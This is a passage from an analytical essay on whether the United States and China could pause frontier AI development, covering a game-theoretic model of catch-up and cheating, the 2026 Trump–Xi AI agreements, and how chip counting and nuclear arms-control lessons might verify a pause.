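Stefan Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. The size of that danger also affects how far the United States could slow down. A government worried about losing control of AI could accept a delay longer than its lead if America would lose some business and prestige by falling behind. But if a Chinese lead would mean permanent subjugation, even a delay shorter than the American lead would be a gamble, because nobody knows exactly how large that lead is.

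### How long could a halted leader stay ahead?

A country with a six-month lead may be able to halt for more than six months before its rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

In this model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. In a simplified version with constant speeds and a starting gap of 100 points, the follower gains about 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, or 16.7 in total. While the leader moves at the same speed, the follower stays six months behind (100 ÷ 16.7). Once the leader halts, the follower closes the first 50 points in about four months.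 The remaining 50 take about eight months, because diffusion has by then fallen to 6.6 points a month and keeps falling as the gap narrows.

The general formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from research when the leader halts. Here *δ* is 13.3% and *u* is 3.9, which gives 12 months.

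The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had proposed both as judgements, and then calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In the full model, where AI speeds up research and compute doubles every six months, 81% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion, though nobody has measured the real share. In the simplified version, the share would be 58% if the lead were eight months and 94% if it were four.

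If the leader halted with a six-month lead, a follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. How long the United States could pause without losing its lead therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, which is disputed. A six-month lead might last a year if they depend heavily on those models, but little more than six months if they rely mostly on their own research.

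The United States could try to lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, for example through better laboratory security, lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5. The two cuts differ in size, so this doesn't show that secrecy works better than chip controls, and Gan doesn't include the cost of either.

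The same equations suggest that China could also recover from a pause. If it stopped for six months while the United States continued, its lag would double to a year, but the wider gap would also give it more to copy. In the simplified version of the equations, China would make up half of the added lag about five months after restarting and four fifths within a year. It could not count on this if American companies stopped distillation, or if the United States gained a decisive advantage in the meantime.

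In Gan's scenario, a pause by the leader greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan again assumes that this chance is 75% if the leader develops AI at full speed, and adding a racing follower raises it to 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. But Gan also assumes that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening. If the follower's AI stays dangerous, the leader's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

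The leader could also slow down without stopping. It can stay ahead indefinitely if its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Matching that speed would take 0.86% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% in a full-speed race. The common rule in Gan's earlier model of three laboratories allowed only 0.06%. After about 14 months, a foreign rival would overtake laboratories that followed that rule.

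Some ways of slowing down would be worse than racing. In Gan's model, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% if a government lets its developers go at full speed until the monthly risk reaches a ceiling, and slows them only then. This is because the delay comes late and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous AI. A government that slowed its developers from the start would do better.

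### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese government's list of results, includes one item on AI. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has almost the same wording. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

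The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, doesn't mention the agreement (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

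| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions | Both presidents agreed that people must be involved | No mention |
| Human control in general | Not in the AI passage of the September fact sheet or in Bessent's remarks | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |

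The differences over September are minor, and both governments confirm the channel. But neither text defines an incident or requires a government to report one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use the channel, or what each would tell the other. The channel also links governments, while companies run the AI systems, so in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion it would help only if companies had to detect accidents quickly and report them to their own governments.

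The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could help if one country mistook the other's AI accident for an attack. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued working groups that could keep problems from escalating.

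The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is weaker because it rests on Bessent's account, and his wording varied. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke only of "major" military actions. An AI that chose a single drone's target without human involvement would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even if they did, outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is technically involved. Xi and President Biden made a narrower commitment in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

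BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's account contains nothing so specific, and the phrase may just be a loose description of the other understandings.

Xi called for human control of AI in July, in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen, but he has not said what limits China would accept to achieve it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that before the September meeting Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Relations have since warmed, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes, and the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day the presidents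 met. None of these commitments slows AI development in either country.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A mutual pause would let both countries slow down for much longer than either could alone. In Gan's scenario, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If both keep to it for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is 79%.

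Each country would still be tempted to restart in secret, and the temptation grows because both keep building data centres during the pause. If compute doubles every six months, a country that starts cheating after 24 months has 16 times as much as it had at the beginning. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so its own research goes only about four times as fast. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated from the first day, but 8.6 if it waited a year and 5.7 if it waited two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would find it before the follower took the lead only in the first case.

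Inspectors therefore have to look more often as the pause goes on, which costs more. Gan gives an example with invented values. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of inspection, and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if its rival finds out in time and restarts, both return to the race and get 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery is just enough to deter cheating, because a 32% chance of 1 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5.

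The table shows what it costs each country to maintain that 32% chance as the time for a response shrinks.

| Months into the pause | Months in which to answer cheating | Cost of inspection | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the agreement becomes worth no more than a race, and after that the two countries would refuse to pay for enough inspection. Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, since this makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. If inspection costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. The example stops there because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to overtake the leader.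 If inspection costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the cheated country needed two months to restart its own programme, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

All these dates depend on assumed inputs, including the value of winning, the cost of inspection and the 12-month catch-up time. Gan presents them as illustrations, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. They are also very sensitive to the assumed chance of catastrophe, which the example sets at 40% in a race and 10% in a pause. With the 80% and 2.3% from Gan's wider scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival.

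The test of deterrence is also too lenient for a real government. An agreement can pass even if an attempt to cheat would have a 68% chance of success, on the theory that a rational rival wouldn't try. Even if each country spent everything it gained from the agreement on inspection, a follower that cheated from the first day would succeed about half the time. But Gan counts the leader as beaten as soon as the follower overtakes it. In the same model, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months while its rival cheated would restart, regain the lead and finish first, in month 39.6. A brief Chinese lead might do the United States little lasting harm, particularly if nuclear deterrence held.

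When rivals have similar amounts of compute, each has less time to respond if the other cheats. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months by cheating from the start, and no agreement would be possible at the assumed cost of inspection. American chip controls might therefore make a pause easier to police, but they could also make a pause less attractive to China. If China expected a race to give it 45% of the control over the future rather than an equal share, cooperation would end at month 10.8. As in the coordination game described earlier, both countries might race even when an agreement would suit them better.

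### How inspectors would check a pause

Plan A, a proposal by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI development for longer than Gan's example does. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The pause in Gan's example comes at an earlier stage, when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research, so its dates can't be used to estimate how long Plan A would hold. But the same problem would arise if both countries kept adding compute during the five-year pause.

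Under Plan A, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must open their research to scrutiny.

Chips are a good thing to count because only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could compare the factories' records with each country's declaration, then visit data centres and check serial numbers. A very large undeclared site would be hard to hide, since it would need as much electricity as a city and give off a lot of heat.

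Counting a country's chips doesn't show what it uses them for. During a pause, it would still want to run existing models for its hospitals and offices, and the same chips can train new ones. Auditors could look for signs of training, such as thousands of chips exchanging data and running at full power for weeks. They could also ask an operator to log its work, then rerun small random samples to check whether the results match the log.

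China's first declaration of its chips might already be false, because Beijing would have to either admit to having smuggled Nvidia chips or leave them out. A secret programme might need only a fraction of those chips. SemiAnalysis found traces of such chips in trade records, but inspectors couldn't work out which building to visit from a rough total.

**Inspection could expose secrets.** The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan cites them but counts only the money and effort inspection takes. A list of data centres would help a government planning sabotage. Access to American research would be worse for the United States, because it would speed up diffusion, which in Gan's model shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. Inspectors who leaked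 American methods would therefore shorten the lead they were supposed to protect.

This is a strong objection to opening research to a rival but a weaker one to counting chips, because an inspector can read a serial number without seeing the model that runs on the chip. The two countries could start by counting chips and add checks on training later, though they would have less assurance until then.

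**Better algorithms need less hardware.** Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued through a pause, a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 35,000 after one year and 550 after five. That is fewer than the about 760 H100s that count as significant under the new American chip rule, and a country could hide them in an ordinary office building.

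Progress would probably be slower than that during a real pause, because developers find better methods partly by running large experiments, which the agreement would ban. But safety researchers might still discover efficient methods by accident, and at the stage where Plan A calls for a pause, AI systems could look for them too. Counting chips would probably remain useful throughout a pause of a year or so. In a five-year pause, the countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and would come to depend on spies and whistleblowers to find the smallest projects.

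### Which lessons of nuclear arms control carry over

Arms-control negotiators learned to judge inspections by whether they left time to act. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. The same distinctions apply to AI, where an inspector's report is of little use if Washington debates it for six months and a Chinese developer can take the lead in five.

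In 1983 American satellites found a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location broke a treaty on missile defence. The two governments argued about it for six years before Moscow admitted the violation. The delay did little harm, because the radar wasn't finished and one radar could not protect the country from a nuclear attack. A secret AI programme could advance much further in six years, or even in one.

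The methods for counting weapons without revealing how they work can also be applied to data centres. New START, which took effect in 2011, gave every missile its own identification number and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover them to hide their design. Serial numbers and sealed equipment could similarly let inspectors count the hardware in a data centre without seeing how it works.

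But nuclear treaties left each country with a large reserve. New START allowed 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, so a country that hid another 50 still could not have escaped retaliation. Two countries in an AI pause would have no such margin if one hidden cluster could produce a decisive advantage. They would have more room for error if nuclear weapons continued to deter conquest, as they probably would. The countries could also gain a margin by agreeing to limit the growth of their compute, which would slow the clock in Gan's model, but they would give up some of the economic benefits of AI.

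China has less experience of such inspections than Russia. It has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and Plan A would ask it to let foreigners count the chips that much of its economy might depend on by 2035. A signed treaty also doesn't guarantee continued access. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen that November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

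START took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, even though the United States and the Soviet Union had already been discussing nuclear limits for more than a decade. Plan A's date of 2029 gives Washington and Beijing about three years. They could use that time to test ways of counting chips and agree on what each would report through the new channel, even if neither is yet willing to pause.
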